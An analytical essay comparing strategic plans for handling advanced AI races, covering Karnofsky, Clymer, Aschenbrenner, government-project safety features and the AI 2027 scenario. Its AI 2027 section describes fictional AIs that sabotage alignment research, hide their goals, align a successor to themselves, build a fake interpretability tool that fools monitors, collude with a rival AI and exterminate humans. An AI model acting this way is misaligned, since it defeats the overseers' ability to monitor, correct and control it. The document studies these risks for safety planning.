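Phase 3 begins when there is very little risk of anyone deploying a dangerous misaligned AI. Many developers probably have powerful aligned systems by then, and some people or governments may try to use them to seize power. If several groups came close to dominating the world, Magma might support the coalition it thought best, and IAIA might try to broker a settlement that left different regions under different governments.

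This fits poorly with the rest of the plan, because Karnofsky generally wants to leave existing governments in place and let the world as a whole decide how to improve on them. A company that helps one coalition win has made part of that decision itself, and he says little about how it should choose. If the world instead stays much as it is today, with many governments that respect one another's borders, he wants Magma to focus on technology that makes people more capable and gives them more options.

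### One action in four settings

Magma has only rough estimates of how close its rivals are and how dangerous its own AI is. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on those estimates.

Magma has finished a system that could repair the world's security holes. It can deploy the system now, or spend six months on safety work that would cut the risk of the system causing a catastrophe by three quarters. If a careless rival deploys first, the risk of catastrophe is 50%. This example assumes that if Magma deploys first and its system is safe, the system protects everyone from whatever comes later. A close rival has an 80% chance of deploying within the six months, and a distant one has a 2% chance.

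Suppose Magma's system now has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rival is close, waiting carries a total risk of 41% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5%), so Magma should deploy at once. If the rival is distant, waiting carries a risk of about 6% (0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 5%), and deploying at once would more than triple that risk.

| Setting | Risk if Magma deploys now | Risk if Magma waits |
|---|---|---|
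| Close rival, own system 20% dangerous | 20% | 41% |
| Distant rival, own system 20% dangerous | 20% | 6% |
| Close rival, own system 60% dangerous | 60% | 43% |
| Distant rival, own system 60% dangerous | 60% | 16% |

Deploying now is the better choice in only one of the four settings. If Magma faces a close rival and believes its system has a 20% chance of being dangerous when the true chance is 60%, it will deploy and raise the total risk from 43% to 60%. Karnofsky warns against this kind of error, in which a company too readily believes that its own systems are the safe ones.

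The example also favors early deployment by assuming that Magma's safe AI gives perfect protection. If it only halves the danger from a rival's system, and the rival always deploys in the end, most of the case for hurrying disappears. With a close rival and a system that is 20% dangerous, the risk is 40% if Magma deploys now and about 46% if it waits.

A reader asked Karnofsky whether companies would have tests for when to pause or would "know it when they see it". Karnofsky replied that people who think constantly about the risks should in theory be able to make a reasonable decision, but that making a pause likely in practice would take a lot of work. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, later tried to give Magma more definite rules.

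### Clymer's rules for spending on capability and safety

The Magma of *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is in a weaker position than Karnofsky's. In early 2025 it is within a few months of the most advanced AI and may not be ahead of anyone. Clymer assumes AI will be able to do AI research by itself within three years, and that vastly superhuman AI could follow within another year. Magma does not know how hard it will be to make such systems safe.

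The company's only goal is to prevent AIs or a group of people from overpowering democratic governments, even if this requires dangerous actions. It tries to reduce the risks from its own AI, including theft, sabotage of safety research and the pressure that its progress puts on rivals. To make other developers' AI less dangerous, it can prevent more people from getting powerful systems, make safety measures easier to adopt, persuade developers to take safety seriously, and strengthen the world's defences. It also wants more capable AI for this work. It has to divide its staff and chips among these aims.

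Clymer's firmest rules apply until AI makes AI software research about three times faster, which might speed up AI progress as a whole by 1.5 times. Clymer admits that this threshold is fairly arbitrary. Before that point, Magma should develop more capable AI almost as fast as it can. It may spend money and chips on safety, but not enough to slow its progress by more than about 5%, or less than three weeks over a year.

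Most of the safety budget should go to preparing for later, more dangerous systems. Priorities include telling the public and governments plainly what is coming and learning how to get reliable safety research from AIs. If AI made research ten times faster, eight months of research would equal more than six years at the old speed. Clymer expects developers to waste much of this gain if they have not worked out beforehand how to tell good safety research from bad.

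Magma should also prepare security that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. Some measures, such as new security features in chips, take years to develop. Others have to be quick to install, since governments may not require them until less than two years before AI becomes extremely dangerous. Rivals must also be able to adopt these measures, because thieves can target whichever leading company has the weakest protection. Clymer puts protecting model weights ahead of protecting research ideas, because someone who steals the weights of an AI that does research can use that AI to produce new ideas on demand.

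Defensive uses of AI are central to Karnofsky's Phase 2 but are a low priority for early preparation. The AIs most worth defending against will be superhuman or close to it, and Clymer expects any system strong enough to stop them will also be able to work out how to do it.

### Making human researchers unnecessary

Clymer sees three main outcomes for Magma. It could automate its research safely, join a coordinated pause of more than about four months, or let others overtake it. The pause would be best, but a shorter one would probably only delay automated research a little.

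To automate its research, Magma has to build AI researchers that would do at least as well as its own staff at building a safe superintelligence. It does not have to build the superintelligence itself. The AI researchers must be as trustworthy as human developers and the institutions that hold those developers to account. They must also be at least as capable in every way that affects safety, including judging how their work will affect society.

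This is a lower standard than perfect alignment, because human researchers don't always act in society's interest either. But it is hard to show that an AI meets it. To test for skill, Clymer suggests removing a year of safety research from an AI's training data and seeing whether the AI can rediscover the results. Trustworthiness is harder to check, since an AI that was hiding its goals might do equally good work.

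Humans could also lose control of the research before anyone formally hands it over. Clymer imagines AIs completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, as much work as 5,000 people do in eight-hour shifts. A human might still have to press "approve" before a system goes into use, but could not have checked the research behind it. For a while afterwards, the staff might still discover that they had trusted the AIs too soon and be able to recover, but eventually they would have almost no influence.

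### When Magma stops

Clymer thinks Magma should probably slow down significantly at some point after AI has made software research three times faster. Clymer's rules for choosing that point are much looser. If a coordinated pause has a plausible chance of success, Magma should always pursue it. If not, Magma should continue towards automated research as long as it can keep up with its rivals. If a rival is likely to pull decisively ahead, Magma should stop competing and put far more of its resources into safety. Clymer holds the last two rules weakly.

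A company in the leading group can use its position to gain compute and do relevant safety research, and it can still drop out of the race later. A company six months behind may have only a few months to influence anyone, because the leader could soon hand its research to AIs and advance too quickly for outsiders to affect. The trailing company might therefore pause all capability work, move its chips and staff to safety research, and urge governments to intervene.

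So whether Magma should stop on its own depends mainly on its place in the race. Evidence of misalignment also matters, because Magma should not hand its research to AIs it cannot trust. But Clymer doesn't clearly say what a leader should do if its AI looks untrustworthy and its rivals refuse to pause, which is OpenBrain's position in *AI 2027*. Clymer calls an AI dangerous if developing it at full speed would create more than about a 0.3% risk of extreme catastrophe, and "superdangerous" if the risk would be above 50%, but the plan has no rule to stop at either level.

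One reader of *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* thought that Magma should drop out even if it was not leading, but also that other companies would look on with pity and carry on, and noticed that these beliefs conflicted. If OpenAI, which the reader considered the leader, shut down over a dangerous discovery and called in the government, the reader guessed there was perhaps a 15% chance that the other major players would listen. The reader thought they would probably ignore Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek doing the same. Under Clymer's rule, trailing companies like these should drop out, so the companies that do may be the ones least able to persuade others.

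Someone replied that instead of closing, a company could spend everything it had left on safety research and lobbying, which would greatly increase total spending on safety. This is close to what Clymer recommends, and it answers part of the objection, since good research is useful even if it persuades no rival to slow down. Dropping out of the race would also make officials less likely to suspect that the company only wanted to slow the leader to catch up.

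Another reader wanted Magma to pause just before AIs could take over the research, but did not know how to arrange it. A third said AIs might take over the more objective parts of research but not the more subjective ones, and wanted Magma to develop wise AI advisers before any handover.

### How close to the front, and who keeps order

Karnofsky and Clymer disagree about how long a careful company must stay near the front. Karnofsky wants careful developers, taken together, to have AI at least as powerful as everyone else's. Magma could fall back if other careful companies remained strong, but if they all gave up, nobody would have the systems needed to contain dangerous AI. Clymer thinks Magma should establish a place near the front early and may later have to give it up.

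Karnofsky and Clymer differ partly because they start from different assumptions. Karnofsky's Magma has at least six months to spare and can hope to protect the world before anyone else deploys a dangerous system. Clymer's Magma is level with its rivals, and an intelligence explosion could quickly make its defences obsolete. If it fell six months behind, trying to catch up would probably do little to protect anyone. Karnofsky would also turn to governments if careless developers pulled ahead, but he hopes that an agency will already be in place to advise those governments.

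In 2022 Karnofsky thought it was too early to push for a regulator. He wanted people to work out how to monitor AI projects around the world and how to judge whether a system was dangerous. One reader had little hope that a society that could not get around its own antitrust laws would manage global monitoring, and hoped that better institutions, such as prediction markets, would improve its decisions. Karnofsky replied that these reforms might take too long. The same worry applies to IAIA, since international agencies also take years to build.

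Clymer judged that there was little political will to coordinate, and wrote a plan for a single company that doesn't rely on an agency. Under this plan, Magma should press for regulation, agree with other developers in advance on what would trigger a slowdown, and improve the methods for checking that everyone complies. But the long pause that Clymer prefers would need someone to do the checking, and Clymer does not say who. Companies could inspect one another, but a company that wants to race has little reason to let its rivals in. A voluntary IAIA would face the same problem, so Karnofsky's 2025 view of the race strengthens the case for giving it legal powers.

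Even an agency that could only inspect and report would help Magma decide when to deploy. In the earlier example with perfect protection, suppose Magma's system has a 20% chance of being dangerous and its rival is equally likely to be close or distant. Without more information, Magma's best choice is to deploy at once, at a risk of 20%. If IAIA could tell it how close the rival was, Magma would deploy at once if the rival was close and wait if it was distant, and the average risk would fall to about 13%.

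## A government project: Aschenbrenner's forecast and later versions

The agency in Karnofsky's story inspects and advises, but the company still decides what to build. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take over that decision. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published the book-length essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the government will have some form of superintelligence project, which he calls The Project.

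Aschenbrenner expects the US government to pay too little attention for years and then act suddenly, as it did in March 2020, when Congress approved Covid spending worth more than 10% of GDP. He thinks officials will become frightened around 2026 or 2027, perhaps because an AI hacks critical systems by itself or Chinese spies are found in American AI companies. In his forecast, the leading companies then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress approves trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

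The government might not own the result, since Aschenbrenner envisions a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls the plan the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. That description overstates government ownership but is fair about government control.

Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a prediction, and says he would almost never favour such heavy government involvement in an industry. But he spends much of the chapter arguing that the country needs the project, so it is also a recommendation. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his prediction makes the dangerous race it describes more likely. It draws on research by Nathan Sears, who found that governments failed to remove the great threats of the twentieth century because they treated them as matters of national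 defence rather than as dangers to all humanity.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, took up the idea and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches humans at every mental task. The recommendation could mean that Aschenbrenner foresaw the politics correctly, that he helped to shape them, or both.

### Why a company cannot protect its own lead

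Aschenbrenner's argument begins with security. He thinks a private company probably couldn't stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a model's weights if that became its top priority. The company would need spy agencies to help vet and monitor its staff, and armed protection for its data centres. A thief with a copy of an automated AI researcher could start their own intelligence explosion, and might get through it faster by taking less care. Aschenbrenner believes this problem alone requires a government project.

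Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, agree about the danger but make the remedy look much harder. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces operators. They conclude that until American AI companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". Some of the intelligence professionals they interviewed said China could win at the last minute by waiting until an American company was close to superintelligence, stealing what it needed, quietly sabotaging the company's work, and passing the stolen technology to leading Chinese companies.

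The buildings and equipment are also vulnerable. Harris and Harris toured a data centre with former special forces operators, who found a way to disable the $2 billion site for $20,000 to $30,000. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Many of the transformers and generators that such sites need come from China. A single Taiwanese firm makes about 70% of the small controllers that monitor servers, which can run even when the server is off. Harris and Harris expect that moving these supply chains to America or its allies will take years. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and they redacted many details, so outsiders cannot check all of it.

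A merger would not fix these weaknesses, because a government project that bought the same parts would have the same problems. The merger would also concentrate the country's AI development in fewer places, making each a better target. The security argument therefore supports early government help with security more strongly than it supports a merger. Harris and Harris say much of this work could start without a national project.

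### How a longer lead is supposed to buy safety

If security holds, the project can use its lead to improve safety. *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that a lead of two years instead of two months could make all the difference to safety. A project two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion and still be eighteen months ahead, while a project two months ahead would end up four months behind after the same pause. Aschenbrenner expects that a project with only a two-month lead would not pause at all. He calls using a lead in this way "cashing in" part of it, which means the same as burning the lead.

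In the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner says he thinks alignment is a solvable problem. He expects improved versions of today's methods to work on AIs somewhat more capable than humans and, like Karnofsky, would have those AIs help align more capable ones. But he worries that the step from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI might take less than a year. Extra months would let people investigate a warning sign before they trained the next model.

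Aschenbrenner would also use the time to prepare for failure. He would keep the AIs on a network with no outside connection and perhaps use as much compute to monitor them as to run them. He would consider removing biology and chemistry from their training data, so that an AI that escaped control would have fewer ways to cause a catastrophe.

It is not clear where a two-year lead would come from. Amodei estimates that a careful American company could wait at most a few months before another American company passed it, and that American models are seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A merged project would have no American rivals, so it could wait for as long as its lead over China lasted. The merger would extend the possible wait from a few months to six to twelve, even if nobody built a better model.

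This is the best safety argument for centralising, but it still gives the project at most half of Aschenbrenner's two years, and far less than the many years Lifland thinks alignment needs.

### Whether the project would provoke a race

The merger could also shorten the lead if it made China try harder. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect an American project to alarm other countries, especially if the government compared it to the Manhattan Project. China might then enter the race in earnest or threaten to sabotage American data centres.

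Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt to dangerous AI development. They compare a US national project with three alternatives. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development together and eventually use them. In "Light-Touch", private companies continue with little government involvement. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold one another back by threatening to disable any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each as follows:

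| Scenario | AI escapes human control | Misuse by criminals or terrorists | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements. Compared with leaving AI to private companies, they rate a national project as reducing only the risk of misuse, because fewer people can get hold of dangerous models, and as increasing the risks of war and of lasting bad government. They accept that centralising could lengthen the American lead and make a later halt easier to organise, but they still rate the risk of losing control as high.

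Aschenbrenner does not think American restraint would keep China out of the race. He expects enormous AI revenues and trillion-dollar data centres to get Beijing's attention whatever Washington does. If he is right, launching a government project would add little to China's reaction.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that China needs twelve months to reach the present American level. If the launch of an American project makes China work twice as fast, the lead falls to six months, and the merger must gain six months to make up for the loss. If China was going to double its pace anyway, the merger can only help. Neither *Situational Awareness* nor Barnett and Scher offer much evidence about which is more likely.

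Aschenbrenner thinks a country a couple of years ahead in AI could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they were used. He concedes in a footnote that this would give countries a big incentive to disable one another's data centres while they still could. He proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would give up its own superintelligence project and accept safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs. He thinks a treaty before then would be too unstable, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months.

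But China would have the most to gain from sabotage just when Aschenbrenner wants to make the offer. It would also have to trust a promise from a country that would soon be strong enough to break it. The deal would be more credible if the United States could offer something that would still protect China once the United States had that strength, but Aschenbrenner does not say what that would be.

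### Whether officials would spend the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner argues against leaving the decision to companies because competition could push all of them to race. In 2024 he wrote that no AI company had shown much willingness to make costly sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in late 2026 is a small exception. A government project could slow down without losing customers or being overtaken by another American company. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would handle such decisions well, but he thinks the alternative is close to "praying for the best".

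The reasons for starting the project would make it harder to slow down. Officials who believe that a few months could decide a war will regard every month of delay as a military loss. In Aschenbrenner's example, safety tests give ambiguous results, and a three-month delay would give researchers more confidence. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Harris and Harris also expect competition to pressure a national project to deploy its systems before anyone knows how to control them.

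Barnett and Scher add that people have to move slowly to notice problems as well as to solve them, so a project that races is likely to solve only the easiest ones. If an important problem needs ten years of research, even a two-year lead is too short, and the project has to recognise that and stop. Aschenbrenner would reply that millions of AI researchers could do ten years of work in one. That depends on whether people can trust the AIs' research, which was also Magma's difficulty when it wanted AIs to check one another.

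Barnett and Scher also suggest that a project seeking a military advantage could need less time if it aimed for one particular capability, instead of building a superintelligence and then deciding what to do with it. It might then be able to use weaker AIs, which are less likely to escape control. Barnett and Scher still think the project would be too dangerous, and want it to be ready to switch to designing and enforcing a worldwide halt.

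### Rules that would let the project stop

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development, and asks how to make such a project safer if it does. The report announces four priorities but sets out only three. The project should keep reassessing how hard alignment is, stay able to give up the race, and plan from the beginning for what it will do if it succeeds. Hastings-Woodhouse then proposes seven safety features:

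1. Fast reporting. Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scale up compute by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a list of dangerous ones. An emergency channel would copy the CRITIC system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.
2. Pauses. Any member of the technical staff can have a training run stopped, but longer pauses need approval from more senior people. The President can also order a stop.
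3. A board with legal power. Congress authorises a civilian board of technical experts to approve or forbid the training of larger models and their use inside the project.
4. Auditing and risk monitoring. One team checks whether the safety rules are working, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Neither manages the risks itself.
5. A geopolitics division. It tracks rivals and plans for crises such as stolen weights or a threat of war. It is separate from the teams that build the AI, because they might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.
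6. A verification project. It develops ways to check compliance with a future treaty, such as controls built into AI chips.
7. A plan for automated research. It limits how much authority AIs can have and how far they can speed up research, since research that goes 30 times faster may need at least 30 times as many hours of human review.

The most important rule puts the burden of proof on the technical teams. Before the project trains a large model, uses it internally or gives it access to more systems, they must present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The project can go ahead only if a supermajority of the board votes for it. If the evidence is ambiguous, as in Aschenbrenner's example, the project stops.

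Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of 2025, so pauses are likely, and following the rules would delay the project's goal until there were scientific breakthroughs. A project with these rules would use its lead for safety by default. But a government that started the project to win a race would have good reason to reject the rules, or to appoint board members who worried more about China than about misalignment.

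Centralising helps in one respect. Anthropic's safety policy allows the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer gets ahead. A government project could set one standard for all American development, so no American company could gain by being careless. The project would still face pressure from China, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that this could affect how much risk the board tolerates.

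### Who would check the project

Aschenbrenner thinks it would be reckless to let a company's chief executive command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. He prefers the institutions that already control America's nuclear weapons, including the courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders. He doesn't want to repeat the Manhattan Project, which Congress did not know about, so he wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

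Aschenbrenner's own argument about dictators weakens this case. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he warns that a ruler with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with perfectly obedient machines and no longer have to fear a coup. An American president with the same machines would not need generals who might refuse an order. The institutions he trusts have worked for more than two centuries partly because leaders needed other people to carry out their decisions.

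Harris and Harris make a similar point about less senior people, warning that an official appointed for four years to oversee the project might end up with more power than any leader in history. They see no easy solution, because checks take time to build and slow the project down, while secrecy requires the group in charge to stay small. They want the people who oversee the project to speak directly to its researchers, and propose that nobody be allowed to question a highly persuasive AI alone. They also want all the checks in place before the AI is powerful enough to need them, since a small group that already controls the AI could block new checks.

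The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would deal with only part of this problem. It would judge whether a system is technically safe and leave decisions about its use to others, so that the board itself does not become too powerful. It could stop the project from using an AI that might escape control, but it could not stop a president from using a safe, obedient AI to stay in office. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider danger of concentrated power for others to address.

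Private development has the same weakness, since a chief executive could also misuse an obedient superintelligence. Several competing companies might keep one another in check, but Barnett and Scher doubt that this would spread power much more evenly. The choice between government and private development matters most if one company is likely to pull far ahead. In that case someone will have enormous power either way, and more people are entitled to question elected officials than a chief executive, at least at first.

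### The forecast in late 2026

When *Situational Awareness* appeared, critics questioned its assumptions about how soon AI would match human workers (e.g. Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024). By December 2026, the politics had fallen further behind the forecast than the technology had. Some of the alarming events had happened. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (Federation of American Scientists) describes how hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public health system.

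The US government did not respond by merging the companies. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29. Despite its name, the accord is not about a superintelligence project. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the administration had told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the term for AI in general.

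The federal government had also started the Genesis Mission, which brings scientists, companies and universities together to use AI to speed up scientific research. The AI companies remain separate competitors, although a favourable account in Improve the News's *Trump Launches Genesis Mission AI-Powered Scientific Initiative* compares the mission to the Manhattan Project.

This voluntary accord is closest to Barnett and Scher's Light-Touch scenario. Its outside auditors resemble one of Hastings-Woodhouse's seven features, but the accord gives no one the legal power to stop a training run and does not combine the companies' leads.

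The forecast could still come true, since its window runs to 2028. Aschenbrenner expected companies to agree to a merger much as they agreed to voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. The accord shows that the White House can still get such agreements. His historical comparison also allows for a delay. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, and the full American effort began in December 1941. With a similar gap after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, the project would start in the second half of 2028.

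Aschenbrenner thought such a late start would be much worse than an early one. By then, the intelligence explosion might already be under way, and China might already have the weights. The government would have to organise a merger and build a chain of command in the middle of the crisis. It would also have no time for the years of supply-chain work that Harris and Harris consider necessary, so it might take control of a lead it could not protect.

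## AI 2027: the vote, and the ending in which the company races on

In *AI 2027*, the government steps in only once the intelligence explosion has begun, as Aschenbrenner feared it would. In October 2027, officials join OpenBrain's executives on a committee that must decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against them. By then the AI does most of the company's research, and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

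### How the lead shrinks to two months

At the start of the story, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. China has 12% of the world's AI compute, and its government begins merging the country's AI companies into one effort led by DeepCent.

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies in February 2027 steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. They use an insider's login to copy about 4% of the model from each of some 25 servers, and they finish in under two hours. Another spy passes research secrets to Beijing until the summer. By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but it works more slowly because it has 10% of the world's compute to OpenBrain's 20%.

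OpenBrain's American competitors are further back. In July they release systems that nearly match OpenBrain's from January. They ask for regulations to slow OpenBrain down, but the President already supports the company, and such rules would not have slowed DeepCent. China is interested in an arms-control treaty, but American officials prefer to extend their lead.

### The evidence against Agent-4

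In September OpenBrain finishes Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. The company runs 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. The progress multiplier is also about 50, so each week OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress as human researchers would make in a year. A month's pause would give up about four years of that progress.

Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned. Most of its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and only a small part rewarded honesty, which the training process could check only on narrow technical questions. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research and gain influence, and it treats OpenBrain's rules much as a ruthless executive treats regulations. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. To keep this hidden, it does most of its alignment research properly and sabotages the small part that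 might expose it.

The safety team has three kinds of evidence:

- Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks. Noise should make an AI worse at a task, unless the AI was using some of its ability to do the task badly.
- Detectors that read Agent-4's internal activity show it thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work that has nothing to do with either.
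- The team has deliberately built misaligned models, and its methods cannot reliably correct them or detect their scheming. If Agent-4 were scheming, the team might therefore see roughly what it sees now.

None of this is proof. The detectors give false alarms, and the deliberately misaligned models show only that OpenBrain could fail to detect a scheming model. OpenBrain can't settle the question by reading Agent-4's reasoning, because Agent-4 does not think in ordinary language.

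It may be optimistic to assume even this much evidence. In a footnote, AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming. Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman at the relevant work, and a real company might put much more or much less effort into looking. Agent-4 might also need to do less sabotage than in the story. If nobody had noticed anything, there would have been no vote, and OpenBrain would have continued by default.

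### The case on each side

The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it can finish more tests, and to have the older Agent-3 design a weaker but more transparent system. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but worried about DeepCent. Then a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments call for a pause. The White House, which is also worried about how much power OpenBrain has, sets up a joint Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

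The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that trusting it any longer creates a serious risk of AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that Agent-4 can do little harm while other AIs watch it in a secure data centre. If the company slowed down, America would lose its lead unless the government attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise, with extra safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

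The committee members also have personal reasons to continue. According to the AI Futures Project's summary of the story, the executives and officials making the decision would lose a lot of power if they slowed down.

But a member with no such interest could also vote to continue. As an invented example, suppose a member initially sees a 30% chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, and expects warning signs like these from 80% of misaligned systems and 30% of aligned ones. After seeing the signs, the member should raise that estimate to about 53%.

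The right vote then depends on how the member compares losing to China with losing to an AI. If a future under American control scores 100 and an AI takeover scores 0, continuing has an expected score of 47, assuming OpenBrain then wins the race. Slowing down halves the chance that the American AI is misaligned, but gives China an even chance of winning with an AI as risky as Agent-4 is now. A member who scores Chinese control at 30 gets about 44 for slowing down and should vote to continue, even though Agent-4 is probably misaligned. A member who scores it at 80 gets 55 and should vote to slow down.

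Both members should prefer a treaty that gave each country time to take the same precautions. Such a treaty would score 73 if it kept the United States ahead. The committee's worst mistake may therefore be assuming that no treaty is possible, since China offers one a month later.

### What happens after the vote to continue

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the other ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down, so the two endings differ by two people's votes. OpenBrain changes the document that sets out how its models should behave and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique. The warning signs disappear, and the company's leaders are too easily convinced that they have dealt with the risk. But Agent-4 is still misaligned and has become more careful.

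Agent-4 now has to work out how to align Agent-5 to itself. Its own goals are a jumble of drives that it doesn't fully understand, so it gives Agent-5 the simpler goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Most of this research looks just like the work OpenBrain asked for, since much the same methods are used to make an AI loyal to Agent-4 as to people. When weaker AIs flag something suspicious, Agent-4 claims the research is too complicated for humans to understand.

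OpenBrain begins using Agent-5 internally in November. Older models still monitor it, but the obsolete Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for inspecting AI systems, which gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

DeepCent is now three months behind. China's leader fears American power and misaligned AI, and offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans support negotiating. The President agrees to continue after OpenBrain's leaders ask him, "Why stop when we are winning?"

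Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials, and people who doubt it look like conspiracy theorists. Humans could probably still turn it off in December 2027, so it avoids open rebellion and gathers influence slowly. AI 2027 describes that month as probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control of their future.

In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI tells Beijing the same about America. The two AIs have different goals but have secretly agreed to help each other against humans. Both countries open special zones where AIs run factories with few legal restrictions, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month.

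In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which the two countries replace both systems with a shared successor, Consensus-1. The new system is supposed to help people everywhere flourish. Each country inspects the other's work, but the AIs have designed Consensus-1 to serve themselves. For a time life gets much better, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. In mid-2030, when the robot economy needs the remaining land, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

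### What the vote causes and what the authors assume

The vote gives Agent-4 the chance to design its successor, Agent-5. Extinction is still not certain at that point, because people could reject Agent-5, accept China's offer or keep AI out of the armed forces. Each of these decisions is harder than the last, because Agent-5 controls more and more of the evidence and advice. Several of AI 2027's assumptions make the first mistake this hard to correct.

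AI 2027 assumes that Agent-4 is misaligned and hides it well. Agent-3 is misaligned too, but it only tries to look good and does not plot against the company. If Agent-4 had been like Agent-3, the vote to continue might have led to an American victory, with a few executives and officials in control of a superintelligence. AI 2027 acknowledges that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would have, and calls its account of Agent-4 a best guess.

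Agent-4 must also give a more capable AI the goals Agent-4 wants it to have, which OpenBrain failed to do. This is plausible because Agent-4 has 300,000 fast researchers, while OpenBrain has about ten people who specialise in aligning superhuman AI. But more researchers may not help much if the problem needs slow experiments or is partly philosophical. AI 2027 mentions that an AI might find its successor hard to align, and might then try to escape from its data centre. An escape attempt would give the committee much stronger evidence than it had in October.

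The main argument for continuing is that DeepCent is close behind. With a one-year lead, OpenBrain could have spent months testing Agent-4 and still been ahead. Even with a two-month lead, it could have stopped for a few weeks and voted again, if DeepCent did not speed up. Better security in February might have changed the October vote. But it would not have made Agent-4 safer, and a more confident OpenBrain might have examined it less carefully.

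The last steps of the story also assume that nobody else can stop a superintelligence that wants to kill them. Critics have challenged this assumption in detail.

### Whether defences could keep up

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted most of the story for the sake of argument. But he objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though cancer and ageing have been cured by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest should be able to install air filters and virus detectors in buildings.

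Buterin estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, telling people immediately when they were infected could cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system could cut it 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce it about 18-fold, enough to stop even measles from spreading. Sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses would make a silent attack harder. An AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail even partly, so imperfect defences could deter it.

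These measures need local security forces that the AI does not control, computers it cannot immediately break into, and people who still want to defend themselves. Buterin thinks software will eventually favour defenders, because developers can use AI to find a program's flaws before releasing it. He suggests countering manipulation with AIs that run on people's own devices and are loyal to their users. He would start with officials and programmers, since their decisions matter most in a short crisis.

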